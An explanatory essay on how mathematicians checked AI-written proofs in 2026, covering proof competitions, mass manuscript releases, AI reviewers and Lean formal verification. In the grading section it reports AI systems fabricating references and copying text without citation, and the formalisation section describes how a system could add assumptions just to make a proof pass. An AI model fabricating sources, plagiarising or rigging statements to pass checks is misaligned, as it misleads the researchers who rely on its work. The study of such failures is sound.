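Mathematicians can usually settle disputes about an argument more decisively than interpretability researchers can, because anyone who finds a faulty step can point to it. In 2026, mathematicians had a great many new AI-written proofs to check, and their experience is probably the fullest record of specialists checking dense AI outputs together.

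### Ten unpublished problems

In February 2026, a team of 11 mathematicians set a test called First Proof. They took ten lemmas (minor theorems that help prove larger ones) from their unpublished work and gave AI companies, and anyone else, about a week to prove them with AI. In the team's own trials, models produced a confident proof of every lemma, but only two were correct, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet*.

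OpenAI tried all ten problems with an unreleased model and consulted experts. On 14 February, the day the official solutions came out, its chief scientist said that six proofs had a high chance of being correct. Six days later, the company claimed only five. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) explains that the company had thought its proof of problem 2 was probably right, but changed its mind after the official commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians.

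This is a good example of collegial correction. But unlike most reviewers of AI outputs, the outside readers who set the problems had already proved the lemmas, so they knew where the difficulties were.

After hearing from experts, OpenAI also asked the model to expand or clarify parts of some proofs to make them easier to verify. So specialists checking these proofs sometimes needed more detail, which fits the argument that short explanations hide missing steps.

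Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describes two kinds of error that were easy to miss. Some proofs cited a published result as if it were stronger than it is. For example, a proof might apply a theorem about finite networks to infinite ones, and a reader would have to open the cited paper to find the problem. In other proofs, the crucial mistake was deep inside a tedious calculation.

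Experts are likely to skim both citations and routine calculations, because a human author who understands the difficult parts of a proof usually gets the routine parts right. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, described the temptation to think, "No human who would know what all these words mean would make this mistake!" Terence Tao similarly says in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* that bad mathematicians also used to write badly and emphasise the wrong things, but AI "has broken that signal". Training protected readers from irrelevant neuroscience in the experiments on jargon, but it may offer less protection here, because the technical terms in an AI-written proof are usually relevant and the model uses them fluently.

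### Two days of paid grading

The organisers ran a stricter second round in June 2026. Ten researchers each contributed a problem they had solved but not published, and four publicly available AI systems worked on the problems without human help. One system was ChatGPT-5.5 Pro by itself. University groups had built the other three, in which chatbots checked and improved the answers. Thirty anonymous specialists then judged the systems' answers (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*).

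The graders counted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and probably easy to fix, a standard journals call "accept with minor revisions" (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*). The best system, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, solved six or seven of the ten problems, and ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five. Howlett gives ranges because some answers were borderline. Castelvecchi reports a top score of six and three problems that no system solved.

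Two graders can find the same gap and disagree about whether it is easy to fix, so a borderline grade doesn't necessarily mean that anyone missed an error.

The organisers paid the graders, who met at Harvard for two days. Checking a typical proof can take half a year or more. Lauren Williams, another of the organisers, called grading an AI solution "kind of a painful, thankless task". The systems made things up even when told to check their references. On one problem, several also copied phrases line by line from an earlier paper without citing it.

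The four systems attempted ten problems each, for a total of 40 answers. If all 30 graders worked both days, they spent an average of 1.5 person-days on each answer.

### 722 manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company's unreleased model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

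A single grader spending one and a half days on each of the 722 manuscripts would need about 1,080 working days, or roughly five years. This estimate is rough because the manuscripts may be harder or easier to check than the First Proof answers. Some came with formal proofs, which a program can check. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a formal proof.

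Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error. The error broke an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. Someone who had read only one of the two dependent manuscripts might have found nothing wrong with it. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs, correcting statements, clarifying assumptions and, in one case, updating a citation.

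Reports disagree about who found the errors. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* gives OpenAI's account that its own audit found them. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error in the three withdrawn papers. Until this is settled, the withdrawals are uncertain evidence that outside readers can keep up with such a release.

Many specialists didn't get as far as looking for errors. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal proof. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the roughly 40-page list of abstracts overwhelming. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and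 found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin".

A busy expert who puts an unreadable paper aside is being sensible and avoids accepting a false result. But then nobody finds any error or learns that the result is sound. The same is true of AI-written code that nobody reviews.

Some mathematicians spare their readers this work. *Solution of Laczkovich's Lipschitz mapping problem* (2026) rewrites a proof by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make it easier to understand. Rewriting may also help authors catch errors, because they have to restate each step. In the jargon experiments, people found empty explanations less impressive after writing their own.

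### AI systems as reviewers

Mathematicians who can't read everything increasingly ask AI systems to check proofs. In *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich describes a study in which GPT-6.1 Sol checked papers on the preprint server arXiv. The model picked out each paper's main theorems and searched for counterexamples, meaning cases in which a theorem is false. Each counterexample was then verified and classified by severity.

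| Worst problem found | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Wording that fails in an unusual case, though the intention is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Major error in a central claim | 5.9% | 1.5% |

The bottom row amounts to 39 papers in the earlier period and two in the later one. If the earlier rate had continued, the later period would have had about eight. The fall is probably not just chance, though two papers are too few to estimate its size precisely.

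Gehrunger favors the explanation that some authors had already checked their papers with AI and fixed what it found. But more than a quarter of the later papers acknowledged using AI, and he adds that a model may have more trouble finding errors in AI-generated arguments. The number of reported errors could therefore have fallen because the papers had improved, because the checking had got worse, or both, and we can't tell from the figures how much each contributed.

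The study also looked only for false theorems. A true theorem has no counterexample, so the search would have missed any errors in its proof. The share of papers with serious errors of any kind could therefore be higher than the table suggests.

Two experts tested another AI judge in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) and confirmed 26 of the 29 errors it had reported in AI-written proofs. In the other three, the judge had objected to a proof for leaving out a case that a longer human proof covered but the theorem didn't require. The experts saw the judge's analysis along with each proof, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. Their figures also don't measure how many real errors the judge missed.

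Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes a system called OSVerify, in which one AI agent flags possible errors and another tries to confirm them. It reported mistakes in 11 of OpenAI's preprints. In another paper, it found an error that three leading AI systems had missed in 12 rounds of review. Liu helped build OSVerify and presents these as selected results, so they don't show how often it misses errors or raises false alarms.

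AI reviewers may also share blind spots with the AI systems that write the proofs, in which case adding more reviewers would help less. *Kac's Walk on Rotation Matrices Mixes in Θ(n²) Steps* (2026), which presents a proof developed with AI, treats agreement among AI agents as a reason for further checking. It describes itself as preliminary and asks readers to report errors.

### Why these reports give no detection rate

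OpenAI withdrew or revised 17 of its 722 manuscripts within days. Even if all 17 had real mathematical flaws, nobody could calculate a detection rate without knowing how many manuscripts contain errors that have gone unnoticed.

| Manuscripts that really had flaws | Share of the 722 | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 2% | 100% |
| 50 | 7% | 34% |
| 150 | 21% | 11% |

The top row is possible only if all 11 preprints in which OSVerify reported mistakes were among the 17, or if some of its reports were wrong.

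Case reports also tend to cover the most interesting episodes. *Sparse coloring for isosceles-free grids* (2026), a case study of an AI-assisted proof, states that its three episodes were selected afterwards rather than sampled from all the exchanges with the AI.

First Proof comes closer to giving a rate, because the organisers already had proofs of all ten lemmas. Reviewers judged about five of OpenAI's ten proofs correct. OpenAI had at first expressed confidence in one of the other five, so it could claim to have caught four of those five, or 80%. But with only five proofs, the true rate could be from about 28% to 99%. The calculation also generously counts a lack of confidence as a detected error.

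Formal proofs could make a proper test possible. Researchers could take written proofs that closely follow a formal version, plant errors in half of them, and give all of them to specialists who don't know which contain errors. They could also vary how detailed the proofs are.

### What a formal proof guarantees

People can check some AI results without following any of the reasoning. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with Claude. The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to move the points of a space. If it were true, such a map would never send two points to the same place when a quantity called its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant. The counterexample is a single map, so a checker only has to calculate its determinant and find two points that it sends to the same place. Liu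 reports that a computer verification followed within a day. This fits Fok and Weld's argument, since the example was very hard to find but easy to check.

Most theorems cover infinitely many cases, so they need a proof. In Lean, a computer language for formal proofs, a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from basic axioms and earlier results. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that Lean has had bugs, but that programmers have written versions of its kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them.

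If the kernel works properly and accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms. People still have to check that the statement means what they think it does. Suppose someone formally proves that "for every even prime number greater than 2, the Riemann Hypothesis is true". The proof can be short and valid because no such number exists, but it is no evidence about whether the Riemann Hypothesis is true. An expert would notice the impossible condition at once in a single sentence, but might miss it if it were spread across twenty definitions.

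A similar problem came up on a Lean discussion forum. *MENTA v6* (González, 2025) announced a formal proof that a condition was equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis. The code contained no "sorry", the word that marks an unproved step in Lean. Five minutes later, another user pointed to a line labelled as a "stub", or placeholder, for the zeta function, which the hypothesis is about. Lean can check a theorem about a placeholder, but the result may have nothing to do with the real function.

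Statements can also change while someone is trying to prove them. *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes a system that turns research papers into Lean. For one theorem, it added the assumptions that a solution exists and that the gap between successive approximations shrinks to zero. The original proof used both, although the published theorem didn't list the second. These additions were reasonable, but a system could also add an assumption just to make a proof work. A person has to compare the formal statement with the original to tell the difference.

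Experts can disagree about this comparison too. In September 2026, OpenAI released a proof with about 230,000 lines of Lean. It concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Running the kernel again can't settle whether the formal statement faithfully captures the informal one, which Liu notes is disputed.

A formal proof doesn't guarantee that the written version is right. In August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, all with formal proofs in Lean. Two readers reported in a short note that the written document had a condition reversed. Lean checks only the code, so a formal proof can be valid even if its written version says "at most" where the argument needs "at least".

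The strictness of formal proof helps people find such slips. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) reports that formalising a published theorem revealed a misprint in one of its conditions. The published version required k ≥ md, but a later step needed k ≥ 400md. The printed condition doesn't look wrong, so a reader would have to trace it through to the later step to notice the problem. The theorem's conclusion still held after the correction.

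A formal proof is usually much longer than a human one, and the ratio of their lengths is called the de Bruijn factor, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). Formalisation can make errors easier to catch, even though it makes an explanation worse by the usual measures of technical density. A program checks the long proof, so people can concentrate on the statement and its definitions.

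### Seventeen million lines

The largest test of this division of labour so far is a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The hypothesis is that the zeta function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers whose real part is 1/2. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced that he had proved it with Claude. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean.

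The next day, two organisations issued a joint statement: the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's main mathematics library, Mathlib. They certified that "both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct", as Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports.

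HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) describes the checks that one mathematician carried out, which correspond to the ways a formal proof can mislead:

- **The statement:** The theorem in Alpöge's files matched the Riemann Hypothesis as Mathlib defines it.
- **The assumptions:** The proof used only Lean's three standard axioms and did not assume the hypothesis itself.
- **The files:** All 175,187 of them compiled without errors.
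- **The checker:** Programs developed separately from Lean's official kernel also accepted the proof. One took about 28 minutes and another just over three.

The first check is especially convincing because nobody could have adjusted the formal statement to suit Alpöge's proof. Loeffler and Stoll had described the statement the year before in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). The Lean organisations also ran their checks on an exported copy of the proof that couldn't execute any code, in case the original files contained malicious code. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

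International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that by early December the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its $1 million prize for the problem. The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Alpöge says he doesn't yet understand all the arguments himself. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard was excited by the result but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, and noted that nobody fully understands it.

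A large Lean library is not enough without these checks. On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster posted a proof of a harder version of the Navier–Stokes result, with about 600,000 lines of Lean. When Liu wrote about it later that month, nobody had checked it independently, and Alpöge and Buckmaster had not released the numerical part.

### Proof as a social process

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), by the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis, argued that a proof nobody reads can't earn people's trust. They said mathematicians come to believe a theorem as its author explains the proof to colleagues, referees read it, and other people simplify it and use the theorem in their own work, where a mistake is likely to cause trouble. They were criticising plans to prove computer programs correct, because they thought such proofs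 would be too long and dull for anyone to discuss or reuse. They also argued that the step from what people want to a formal specification must be informal. De Millo and Lipton returned to the subject in 2026 with an attack on unreadable proofs.

Part of the 1979 argument has held up well. The disputes about formal statements are about that informal step, and people still have to settle them by reading and discussion. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, agrees that mathematicians don't work as the formal definition of proof suggests. He calls the idea that they rely on absolute proof "merely a convenient lie", because they don't write their papers in a formal system.

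One reply is that the social process often fails. Andrew Wiles announced his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to applause in 1993, but it contained a serious flaw. Defenders can fairly point out that a reviewer found the flaw and that Wiles repaired it about a year later. The misprinted condition is a better example for critics because it was found through formalisation. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal suspects that other well-known human proofs also have problems.

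Another reply is that human proofs can also be too large for any one person to understand. Buzzard says that in some papers with many authors, each author understands only one part, so nobody understands the whole. But each part of such a paper has at least one person who can explain it, which may not be true of the Riemann proof.

The strongest reply is that formal proof still relies on a social process, but a different one. Mathematicians don't have to discuss 17 million lines if they can discuss the definition of the zeta function, the three axioms and the code of a small kernel. Many people use and test these across thousands of proofs, so an error in them has a good chance of being found. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were right that nobody would read long formal proofs, but people can trust an unread proof if they have good reason to trust the program that checked it.

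This reply addresses only the risk of errors. Mathematicians also read proofs to learn why a theorem is true and to find methods they can use elsewhere, and the kernel's check provides neither. Programs also can't certify a long, unreadable proof as it stands if it exists only in ordinary prose, like those behind more than half of the main results in OpenAI's October release. The experts who could check such a proof may give up before they reach the faulty step.
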